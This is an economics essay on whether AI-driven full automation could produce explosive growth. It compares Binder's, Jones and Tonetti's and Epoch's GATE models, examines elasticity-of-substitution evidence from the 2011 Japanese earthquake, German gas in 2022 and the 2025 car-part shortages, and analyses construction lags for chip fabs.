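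A revision in March lowered the elasticity to 0.3 and added a second scenario. If machines keep improving as they have across US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, Jones and Tonetti find. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. (No real income can be infinite, so this only means that growth accelerates until the model stops being usable.)

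Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to roughly the rate at which people get better at their work, which they set at 0.5% a year in their simulations. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes, even though the elasticity is the same. Much of the gap between slow and explosive forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about whether, and for how long, human labour stays essential. Binder assumes from the start that it does not, so his calculation begins at a point that Jones and Tonetti's economy reaches only after decades, if ever.

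For the next few decades, the timing matters more than the end point. In the January simulations, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years. Jones argues in a separate paper that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links.

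The timing depends on a fragile measurement. To measure how quickly firms have automated tasks since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this step heroic, and from it they infer that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

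In newer simulations from Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides from May, growth reaches 13% a year when improvement at the computer industry's pace spreads to the whole economy. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, dates the 13% figure to 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

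These models also differ from Binder's in two ways unrelated to substitution. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output. In the March version, capital starts at 2.5 times yearly output and wears out at 5% a year. If machines did all the work and that ratio held, investing 20% of output would make capital grow by only 3% a year, while investing all of it would make capital grow by 35%. So a low saving rate can keep growth slow for a while even without a weak link.

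Jones and Tonetti also model the whole economy, including services that no factory buys. They list tasks that may need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Like restaurant meals, these services are outside the loop in which machines make machines. Binder argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to industrial growth. That answers the kindergarten example but not another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, rewiring a renovated building. If installing electrical equipment always needed people, the shortage of electricians would slow the factories too.

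### What GATE lets producers replace

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), treats labour tasks as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Within any task that AI has learned to do, "digital workers", which are AI systems running on chips, can replace people completely. The model then combines the total from all tasks with physical capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity between labour and capital is 1.

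That second choice makes factories a weak bottleneck. With the default settings, a hundredfold increase in labour across all tasks raises output about 20-fold, even if nobody builds another factory or machine. In Binder's fixed-proportions tables, the same increase would raise output very little, because the extra workers would have no equipment. The true effect surely lies between these, and for an increase that large it is probably closer to Binder's answer, because a car plant can add shifts and use its presses more intensively, but it can't increase their use a hundredfold.

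*GATE* also includes land and other resources that investment cannot expand, but their default weight is zero. If users raise it to 0.3, each doubling of labour and capital together lowers output per unit of those inputs by about 19%, and ten doublings lower it by seven-eighths. With the default weight, this decline doesn't occur. Once AI can do every task, labour becomes something the economy can build, and growth settles at a steady rate, much as in Binder's model. Epoch AI points out that the model leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, an effect that might keep growth accelerating.

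Before full automation, a user of *GATE* has to decide what happens to the people whose tasks machines take over. They either move at once to the remaining tasks or never work again. This choice is essential for judging Binder's reply to the weak-link argument.

### If one task in twenty still needs people

A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu can test Binder's claim that displaced workers would leave room for 20-fold growth even if one task in 20 still needed people. Suppose that machines do all but a fraction *f* of tasks, in practically unlimited amounts, and that the displaced workers spread out evenly over the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

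(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

If the displaced workers stay idle instead, the exponent becomes *σ*/(1 − *σ*), the version that Jones and Tonetti use. With one task in 20 left, the two formulas give these increases in output:

| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.6 | 89-fold | 1,789-fold |

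Binder's figure, the smallest in the right-hand column, rests on a cautious assumption about substitution but an optimistic one about how many displaced workers can move to the remaining work. If only one in ten could do so, output with fixed proportions could grow only 2.9-fold, and an economy growing at 0.59 a year would reach that limit in less than two years. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could grow 58-fold even with the same immobile workforce. Binder's reply therefore requires only that either workers or production methods be reasonably flexible.

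The large figures in the table assume that machines supply almost unlimited amounts of every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI only ever added nine times the human input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation. A 400-fold increase would require a vast number of machines, which take time to build. The formula shows how far output could grow before a shortage of people stopped it, but not how fast it would grow.

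At an elasticity of 0.5, and with workers free to move between tasks, automating the first half of all tasks raises output fourfold, and going from 90% to 95% also raises it fourfold. If firms automate the same share of all tasks each year, growth is unremarkable for a long time and then very fast. This helps to explain why the gains in Jones and Tonetti's simulations come so late.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising by at least 30% in a year. Growth could stay below that if people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity were one-third. By their formula, automating the other three-quarters would then raise output eightfold, which is only about 11% a year if spread over 20 years. They think an elasticity that low is rather unlikely, but Jones and Tonetti's March version uses a slightly lower one, so economists disagree about what counts as extreme.

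### Small shortages and large ones

When the supply of one input changes a little, the elasticity hardly matters. The percentage change in total output equals the percentage change in the input times the input's share of costs, a rule called Hulten's theorem. The rule is inaccurate for large changes, as David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) with the example of the 1970s oil crisis. Oil made up about 1.8% of world output in 1972, so under the rule a 13% fall in supply should have reduced output by 0.23%. But buyers could not easily do without oil, so they paid far more for it, and its share had risen to 7.6% by 1979. Using the average of the two shares, the estimated loss is 0.61%, nearly three times as large.

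The CES function gives the same pattern for an imaginary input that makes up 2% of costs. The table shows how much total output falls when producers lose part of their supply of it.

| Supply lost | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 15% | 73% |

The elasticity of substitution hardly matters when the economy loses 1% of an input, but when it loses 90%, the elasticity determines whether the result is a mild recession or a collapse. An input's small share of costs is therefore a good guide to the effect of a shortage only when the shortage is small.

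Jones and Tonetti calculate that if software, which also makes up about 2% of the US economy, became unlimited and free, output would rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Losing nine-tenths of an input of that size would lower output by seven times as much. Even unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 18% at 0.3. Both calculations hold everything else constant, including the number of machines and where people work, so they measure the immediate gain and not the growth that might follow.

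The results for minerals fit this pattern. When Binder made copper mines 20 times as capital-intensive, copper became more expensive but remained available. Mining's small share of costs was therefore a fair guide to the effect, though it would be a poor guide to the effect of losing cesium.

### Changing the recipes after automation

Full automation would change prices a lot. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage. Interest rates would rise from around 5% a year to closer to the growth rate of the machine economy. The recipes in the 2017 tables suit neither such cheap labor nor such high interest rates, so Binder looks for better ones among methods that already exist or that American industry has used before.

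Binder lets each sector replace machinery with labour according to a CES function, with an elasticity in the range that economists have measured. "Labour" here means robots and the chips that control them, so the economy can build both inputs. At the central elasticity, half of the sectors cut their machinery per unit of output by more than 50%, and half more than double their robots and computing. Automation can reduce machinery, contrary to what people usually expect, because a robot that does simple work with cheap tools can be a better investment than an expensive special-purpose machine built to save on wages.

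Binder warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously. Economists measured the elasticity from small differences in wages, but the calculation applies it to a fall of over 90%. Baqaee and Farhi's result shows that, for a change that large, a modest error in the elasticity can produce a large error in the answer.

High interest rates also favour cheap capital, even if it wears out quickly. Suppose a firm can buy a $100 machine that lasts 30 years or a $50 machine that lasts five. Each year the firm pays interest on the price and loses a fraction of the machine to wear. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $8 a year and the flimsy one $12.50. At 100% interest, the durable machine costs $103 and the flimsy one $60. The disposable solar farm in the previous section is an extreme example.

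It is uncertain how much cheaper builders could make ordinary capital by making it less durable. A foundation has to carry its load even if the owner plans to abandon the building soon. Binder had Claude estimate a limit for each type of capital, but the estimates are not based on experimental data. With these limits, cheaper capital raises growth in the model by a little under 0.17 a year, and about half of the gain comes from factories and other non-residential structures.

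A smaller gain comes from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap by running every plant well. Much of the better plants' advantage comes from using less labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap.

The table combines these changes with the removal of offices and other things firms need only for human staff. All the rates assume day-and-night operation, include the cost of robots and computing, and allow for construction at the fastest speeds on record.

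| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper capital and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 months |

### Recipes from 1947

To avoid relying on an assumed elasticity, Binder also used the combinations of inputs that American industry has actually used, as recorded in the input-output tables the United States has published since 1947. If labour had been free, the economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017, so seventy years of progress lowered the maximum growth rate. Manufacturers improved mostly by giving each worker more and better machines, which raises output per worker but also increases the capital needed to produce each tonne of steel. This is worthwhile when workers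 are scarce, but it slows reproduction when factories can make workers.

An automated economy could not run on the recipes of 1947 alone, because they include none for a robot or a data centre. Binder therefore treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. The 2017 island builds the robots and chips and ships them to the others. The islands also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. An island has to use its own year's methods to make anything it cannot import, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 construction methods and law firms. A computer program finds the combination of recipes that gives the fastest growth.

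Of the 398 sectors in the 2017 tables, 97 make something comparable enough to trade. The program mostly takes heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and machinery from the 1987 tables. If the islands do without offices and trade only the goods that Binder can compare most reliably, in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, growth is 1.12 a year. With all 97 sectors, better management and cheaper capital, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year, and the economy doubles in under five months.

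The lower figure is more reliable. Many of the additional comparisons use inflation-adjusted sales, and a dollar's worth of machinery from 1987 may not do the same job as a dollar's worth from 2017. The capital data are also weaker for the early years. Binder had to use the 1963 mix of buildings and equipment for 1947, and estimates of fast growth are especially sensitive to errors in capital. Still, the old tables and the CES function are largely separate ways of estimating what cheap labour would do, and both suggest that the 2017 recipes understate how fast an automated economy could grow.

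Binder's central estimate is a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This assumes that owners reinvest everything. If they consume as much as in the earlier Ramsey calculation, with a discount rate of 10% and an *η* of 1.5, growth falls to between 0.6 and 1.3 a year and the economy takes about seven to 14 months to double.

These gains come mainly from using less capital, so they do little to show whether energy or a particular mineral would limit growth. The CES calculation keeps each sector's materials per unit of output at 2017 levels, so cable makers, for example, cannot switch from copper to aluminium. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of depletion for the new recipes, which use a different mix of resources.

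## Choosing a realistic degree of substitution

Economists have measured elasticities of substitution from 0.03 to 4.3. The lowest come from factories that lost their supply of a part for a few months, and the highest from factories that had six to eight years to adapt to new prices. Nobody has measured an elasticity in an economy that doubles every year, so modellers have to judge which of these cases such an economy would resemble.

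### What an elasticity estimate measures

An input that is hard to replace takes up a larger share of spending when its price rises. For small changes,

% change in share = (1 − *σ*) × % change in relative price.

Researchers can therefore estimate an elasticity from records of prices and spending. In *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, Atalay (2017) plots these records for the main input of four US industries, including furniture. On average, a 1% rise in the input's relative price goes with a 0.85% rise in its share of spending, which implies an elasticity of 0.15.

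A correlation between an input's price and its share of spending can mislead, because buyers also affect prices. If a new fashion leads furniture makers to use more lumber, lumber's price and its share of their spending both rise, so lumber looks hard to replace even if it isn't. Researchers therefore look for price changes with an outside cause, such as a tariff cut. Some ignore prices and measure how far output falls when a disaster cuts off the supply of an input.

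The realistic degree of substitution also depends on how finely a study divides inputs. A car plant can easily buy the same steel from another mill, but it can't use steel in place of a missing airbag sensor. It also matters how long a shortage lasts and how long firms expect it to last. A firm that expects its usual part back in two months will not pay to redesign the product. Finally, firms may be able to cover a small shortage just by wasting less, while a large one affects uses for which nothing else works.

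### When a part disappears for a few months

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 stopped many Japanese factories that supplied plants in the United States. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) used customs records to follow the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies month by month. These subsidiaries bought about 22% of their inputs from Japan, while other firms bought 1%. The study compared them with other multinationals of similar size and industry, and used their exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in for output.

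Output fell by about the same percentage as imported inputs. In May it was 53% below trend. If the elasticity of substitution had been 1, losing half of an input that makes up 22% of costs would have lowered output by only about 14%.

Firms kept most of their workers, who had less to assemble. If firms had instead chosen to shrink in proportion, by laying off workers and cancelling other orders, we could not have learned anything about substitution from the figures. The study also includes actual car production as a further check. Japanese carmakers' North American output was almost 60% below trend in May and returned to normal in September.

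Using data from the six months before and after the earthquake, Boehm and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials at these firms, and of 0.03 between materials as a whole and the plant's own labour and machinery. Other firms that used Japanese inputs could switch materials more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62. The subsidiaries were probably less able to switch because they bought mostly specialised parts from their parent companies. In the published article, Boehm and colleagues (2019) again describe the relationship as close to fixed proportions.

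A single earthquake might be unusual, but American storms and floods had similar effects. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 disasters between 1980 and 2013 that each caused over $1 billion in damage. Listed US companies have to name any customer that buys more than 10% of their output, so the researchers could trace which companies depended on a supplier in the disaster area. They left out customers within 300 miles of the supplier, since the same disaster might have hit them directly.

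Sales growth fell by about four or five percentage points at the damaged suppliers and by two to three at their customers, even though these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of the customers' costs. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar that suppliers lost. The customers' sales did not later rise above normal to make up for the shortfall, so the loss seems to have been permanent.

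Nearly all of the damage came from suppliers that were hard to replace. When a disaster hit a maker of differentiated goods, which have no standard market price, its customers' sales growth fell by five percentage points. When it hit a maker of standard goods, the fall was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The customer's other suppliers also suffered, as they would if firms used inputs in nearly fixed proportions, since a carmaker short of dashboards would then buy fewer seats.

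Broad categories of input are also hard to substitute for one another within a year. Atalay's main estimates cover 30 US industries from 1997 to 2013 and use changes in military spending as an outside source of price changes. When the government orders more ships and aircraft, the price of metal rises for everyone else who uses it. The estimated elasticity between inputs from different industries is slightly below zero, with an upper bound of about 0.2, and Atalay chooses 0.1. The estimate is somewhat higher over two years than over one. The estimated elasticity between purchased inputs as a group and a firm's own labour and capital is 0.8 to 0.9, but it is too imprecise to rule out 1.

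### When producers have years to adapt

India cut its import tariffs sharply after 1991, and by different amounts for different goods, so some materials became permanently cheaper than others for reasons unrelated to any particular factory. Peter and Ruane (2018), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, compared what Indian plants bought before the cuts and six to eight years later. They found an elasticity of substitution of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 6.1) between broad kinds of material, such as chemicals, textiles and metals.

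That is over 40 times Atalay's figure, although both studies use broad categories. The countries and methods differ, but the length of time studied seems to explain much of the gap. In the newest version of the Indian study, Peter and Ruane (2026) find much lower elasticities over shorter periods and for temporary price changes. Over several years, a plant can buy new equipment, reorganise its production or reduce waste. It might also switch products, such as from metal buckets to plastic ones, but that helps less if customers need metal buckets.

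Some inputs remain hard to replace even when firms have years to adjust. The 2018 draft puts the elasticity between energy, materials and services at only 0.9 over the same six to eight years, and Peter and Ruane's 2022 draft also reports a figure below 1. A factory can switch from one metal to another, but it still needs energy to shape either. This is a problem for a solar-powered economy, where energy is the sector that limits growth.

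Capital and labour are also complements in the long run. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. They build this estimate up from individual plants to capture both ways an industry can adapt when wages rise. Each plant can use more machines per worker, and plants that already use few workers can take business from those that use many. A study of single plants would miss the second effect.

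Jones and Tonetti cite this estimate in support of their elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. They argue that the figure for tasks should be 0.5 or lower, because measured substitution between capital and labour includes automation, in which machines take over whole tasks. They also note that computing power's share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power became vastly more plentiful. If computers easily replaced other inputs, their share should have risen as they got cheaper.

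The table lists the estimates. The last column shows how much producers would reduce their use of an input, relative to other inputs, if its relative price doubled.

| Inputs | Time allowed | Elasticity | Fall in relative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and the plant's own labour and machinery, Japanese-owned US plants | 6 months | 0.03 | 2% |
| Japanese and other materials, same plants | 6 months | 0.2 | 13% |
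| Japanese and other materials, other US firms | 6 months | 0.42–0.62 | 25–35% |
| Inputs from different US industries | 1 year | about 0.1 | 7% |
| Capital and labour, US manufacturing | long run | 0.5–0.7 | 29–38% |
| Energy, materials and services, India | 6–8 years | 0.9 | 46% |
| Different kinds of material, India | 6–8 years | 4.3 | 95% |

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 economists made a public forecast based on a low elasticity, and events tested it within a year. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, it supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports. In March, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues estimated in *What If?* that completely stopping Russian energy imports would lower German output by 0.5% to 3%. Their method came from co-author David Baqaee's work with Farhi on the 1970s oil crisis.

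Many people in industry thought this absurdly optimistic. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and some economists expected output to fall by as much as 12%. The critics thought that a chemical plant without gas would stop, then its customers would stop, and so on down the supply chain.

Much of the disagreement was about whether the elasticity was very low or zero. Take an input that makes up 1% of costs, roughly gas's share of the German economy, and suppose that 30% of the supply disappears. The CES function gives these losses of total output:

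| Elasticity | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

The loss with an elasticity of 0.1 is less than a tenth of the loss with fixed proportions, even though the two assumptions sound similar. If even a few users can switch fuels or do without, they free gas for those who can't.

Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline in June and July and stopped them around the end of August. Germany went through a mild recession. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, two of whom had worked on the forecast, found that gas use fell by about 20%, including 26% in industry and 17% among households. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals cut production sharply, but total industrial output declined only slightly.

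Imports helped in two ways. Germany bought more gas from Norway and more liquefied gas from overseas, which arrived through neighbouring countries and new German terminals. It also imported products that take a lot of gas to make. An ammonia plant can't replace gas, but a fertiliser maker can buy ammonia from abroad. A country's elasticity can therefore be well above that of its factories. But the world as a whole has nowhere to import from, so imports could not ease a global shortage of gas or anything else.

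The winter was also mild, which lowered heating demand. The weather was probably not decisive, since German gas stores were still almost two-thirds full at the end of March 2023. A colder winter would have used up more of that reserve.

The outcome is stronger evidence against the predictions of collapse than for the exact forecast. Bachmann and colleagues considered a sudden stop in spring, but deliveries fell in steps over the summer. Firms had months to prepare, and the government spent heavily to support them. Still, a model of the German economy with strictly fixed proportions would have been badly wrong.

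### Cheap parts that stop car plants

Two shortages in 2025 seem closer to the critics' picture. In April, China imposed export controls on rare earths and on magnets that contain them. Cars use these magnets in dozens of small motors and sensors, but the magnets make up a tiny share of a car's cost. Officials were slow to issue export licences, and in May China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier.

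Ford closed its Chicago Explorer plant for a week that month. Suzuki stopped making most versions of the Swift in Japan in late May and resumed in mid-June. Several European parts makers also shut down production lines. Magnets without the restricted elements existed, but a motor designed for a strong magnet does not work properly with a weak one of the same size. Some manufacturers considered shipping unfinished motors to China to have magnets fitted there, because the controls did not cover complete motors. The plants restarted mainly because China issued more licences, and its magnet exports had recovered by August.

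The second shortage involved even simpler parts. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes basic transistors and diodes that often cost a few cents each. It produces many of them in Europe but sends most to China for packaging. The Dutch government took control of the company at the end of September, and China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories.

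Honda stopped its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October because it was short of chips. It also cut production in the United States and Canada, and restarted the Mexican plant about three weeks later. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test and approve a new part before they use it, which normally takes months. Again the original supply came back first, after China exempted chips for civilian use.

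These cases can be reconciled with the German one. German gas users differed greatly in how badly they needed gas, and higher prices led those who needed it least to give it up. A car plant has no low-value uses of a chip to give up. It can reserve scarce chips for its more profitable models, but each car still needs a full set. Both car-part shortages also ended before redesign could have made much difference, so they are evidence only about substitution over weeks and months.

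### What it takes to replace copper

The usual example of an easy substitution is aluminium for copper. An aluminium wire needs a cross-section about 60% larger to carry the same current with the same losses, but weighs half as much. Aluminium is much cheaper per tonne, and its ore is far more plentiful. Most overhead power lines already use it, so an economy short of copper could build its grid with existing technology.

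In other uses, the extra thickness is a problem. A motor with aluminium windings has to be larger to deliver the same power efficiently, and a larger motor may not fit into a robot's arm. Aluminium wiring also needs redesigned connections. American builders put it into many houses in the 1960s and early 1970s, when copper was expensive, but used fittings made for copper. Some of the connections worked loose, overheated and caused fires. Better fittings solved most of the problem, but only after the old ones had been in use for years.

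Replacing copper with aluminium also increases demand for electricity. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a solar-powered economy that makes the switch has to build more solar farms. The switch is still worthwhile if copper runs out, but it is less attractive if copper has only become more expensive and energy limits growth.

### Which figure to use when the economy doubles every year

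For a disruption that lasts months, it is reasonable to assume roughly fixed proportions for specialised parts and an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 to 0.6 for less specialised inputs. With several years to adapt, producers can readily replace one material with another, but the evidence still favours an elasticity below 1 between energy and materials, and between capital and labour.

Calendar time may be the wrong measure for a very fast-growing economy. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, output would grow more than 60-fold in seven years, roughly the time Indian plants took to adapt to new tariffs. If redesign took as long as it does now, the economy would probably be short of something else by the time users had adapted to the first shortage. The short-run elasticities might then apply permanently. This argument is an inference from the studies above, none of which makes it, and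 it could be wrong for several reasons.

Substitution may be easier in a fast-growing automated economy than short-run elasticities suggest. Those elasticities are low partly because existing machines need particular inputs, but old machines make up a small share of capital when growth is fast. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, about 45% of all capital is less than a year old, even if nothing wears out. Builders could design new plants to use different inputs without refitting old ones. Planners would also see many shortages coming, unlike managers who lost their suppliers to an earthquake. Under full automation, AI systems would do the engineering, probably much faster than people do.

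Faster engineering does not remove every delay, because workers still have to build prototypes and run them until they fail. Accelerated tests can shorten this process, but they sometimes miss faults that appear only in normal use, as happened with aluminium wiring. If engineers insist on running a new solar panel outdoors for a year before they mass-produce it, the economy may double before the test ends.

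The choice of elasticity matters far more for some inputs than for others. The table applies several of the values above to two cases. The first is the earlier example, in which the economy can still build power plants, but at four times the original cost. In the second, an input makes up 1% of costs and its supply cannot grow, while all other inputs become unlimited.

| Elasticity | Doubling time with costly power plants | Most that output can grow with a fixed 1% input |
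|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | no growth |
| 0.1 | 3.4 years | 1.7-fold |
| 0.2 | 3.3 years | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.1 years | 100-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.8 years | practically unlimited |
| 4.3 | 1.7 years | unlimited |

For energy, plausible values for the degree of substitution range from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the doubling time varies by only seven months over that range. A modeller can therefore assume fixed proportions for energy with little error. For an input with a fixed supply, raising the degree of substitution from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the number of times the economy can double from less than one to more than six.

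No general elasticity is reliable enough to settle that second case. It would be better to ask whether the particular input already has a working substitute, how long the substitute would take to test, and what making it would require. By these standards, aluminium power lines are clearly a workable substitute, but solar panels made without cesium would still have to be shown to work outdoors.

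## Adding construction time, and the dispute over chip factories

Once producers have chosen their inputs, they still need time to build with them. This delay matters little when the economy grows slowly. At 3% a year, the economy is only 6% larger by the time a two-year project opens. At a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, it is more than three times as large, so the steel and robot hours used in the project could have more than tripled if they had gone into something quicker to build.

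### A lag in a one-sector economy

A workshop again has one kind of machine, which we assume doesn't wear out. Each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and the owners reinvest all of it. If new capital started working at once, the growth rate would be *a*.

Suppose instead that new capital produces nothing for its first *L* years. The machines that start work today came out of production *L* years ago, when the workshop was smaller than it is now by a factor of e^(*gL*). Today's additions are therefore *a* × e^(−*gL*) per unit of capital instead of *a*. Additions per unit of capital are the growth rate, so

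*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*).

Because *g* appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and check it. If *a* is 1 and the lag is half a year, a guess of 0.70 makes the right side e^(−0.35), which is also about 0.70. The table shows the yearly growth rate for other cases.

| Yearly output per unit of capital | No lag | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
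| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.71 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 16.00 | 3.21 | 2.05 | 1.27 |

With a two-year lag, quadrupling what each machine produces less than doubles the growth rate. Quadrupling it again adds less than 0.5 to the rate. The faster the workshop grows, the smaller it was when it paid for the machines now starting up, which cancels most of the improvement. Lags therefore matter more as everything else improves, so the cheaper recipes that Binder found in old input-output tables would speed up growth less than they would without lags.

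Doubling can still take less time than the construction lag. In the middle row, the workshop with a two-year lag doubles every ten months because its unfinished projects contain about four times as much capital as its working machines.

### How much lags slow Binder's economy

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to the input-output tables, with one delay for structures, which make up about half of all capital, and another for everything else. The table gives the growth rate at emergency use, including robots and computing.

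| Average delay for equipment | Structures: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

These are average delays, which Binder reckons are about half the construction time because materials and machines are added throughout the build. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations sit unused for six months, but the last machines sit unused for hardly any time. The six-month delay in the headline estimate therefore corresponds to a year of construction, which is ordinary for a factory today. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months.

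Even in the two-year column, which amounts to every structure taking four years to build, the economy doubles in 17 months with a five-week delay for equipment.

Binder later gave each sector its own lag. Building time depended on the type of structure, and nineteen industries, including smelters, refineries, power plants and chip fabs, also needed time to get a finished plant running. Binder then removed all the time that permits and paperwork take and cut most physical times to the fastest on record, but kept some minimums because concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. Growth was 0.68, compared with 0.79 without lags and 0.66 in the cruder calculation with similar delays. Most of the slowdown came from ordinary buildings, which every sector needs, so the extra detail about individual industries changed little.

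In the faster-growing economy without offices, the same lags lower growth by 23% instead of 14%, as expected from the one-sector formula.

### A long lag in a small sector

An average construction time can hide one very slow sector, and chip fabs are the obvious candidate. Suppose a fab takes three years to build and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year. About six times as many fabs must open three years from now as open today, since e^(0.6 × 3) is 6.05. Builders must start those fabs now, so the economy commits about six times as much capital to fabs as it would if they opened instantly.

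Whether it can afford this depends on how much of its capital goes into fabs to begin with. Imagine an economy that would grow at 0.6 a year without lags, and delay only part of its capital:

| Share of capital with the long lag | Growth with a 3-year lag | Growth with a 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.27 | 0.21 |

If fabs are 1% of capital, a three-year lag lengthens the doubling time by about three weeks. Nothing waits for chips, because the fabs are ordered early enough. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so the top row is probably closer to the truth than the second, unless AI needs far more computing per worker than Binder assumes.

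The sixfold figure is also too pessimistic for a real fab, because it assumes that builders commit all the capital on the first day. If they spread it evenly over three years, the multiplier is 2.8. It would be lower still if they installed the machines last, since machines make up most of a fab's cost. (Binder's rule of halving the construction time gives 2.5 here, so it is slightly too generous for long projects.)

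### When no earlier fabs are under way

All of this assumes that the economy has been growing at 0.6 a year for some time, and that people were already building fabs to support that growth three years ago. When full automation first arrives, nobody will have been building those fabs in advance.

If chipmakers had been planning for growth of 14% a year, the fabs already under construction would raise capacity by about half over the next three years. An economy growing at 0.6 a year would need six times today's capacity by then. Extra money can speed up work on half-built fabs but can't open fabs that haven't been started.

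After three years, capacity jumps because everything that builders started on the first day opens at about the same time. A construction lag like this delays growth and then causes a surge, but it does not permanently lower the growth rate by much. Still, in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, lags of a few months stretch the first doubling of electricity output from 2.4 years to about four.

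How bad the chip shortage gets depends on what companies build before full automation, and they are building a lot now. ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, reported in mid-2026 that its customers were still speeding up their expansion plans (ASML, 2026).

### The dispute

One commenter on Part 1 thought cutting-edge chips would plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year with current technology. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, so they and Binder disagree less than it may seem.

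Binder, posting as djbinder, argued that chips need only a small share of capital and that a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times. Binder also pointed out that Part 1 describes an economy already arranged for fast growth, not how quickly today's economy could start growing that fast. A commenter replied that they doubted heavy spending could achieve such an enormous expansion of so complex an industry. They suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

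An engineer who develops AI systems for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States gives a much lower estimate. The engineer considers an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that advanced chip production would grow 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two or three years, compared with 14% without it, even if capable humanoid robots were also available. The doubling time would fall from a little over five years to a little over four. If every sector needed advanced chips in fixed proportions and chip output never grew faster than this, the whole economy would eventually be limited to the same growth rate.

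The engineer gives three main reasons. Advanced chips need lithography machines that only ASML makes. A new fab then takes one or two years to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 and nobody can reliably simulate that. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a fab makes chips, can also take months to pass through thousands of steps. The engineer thinks robots would add little because fabs have already automated nearly everything except repairs.

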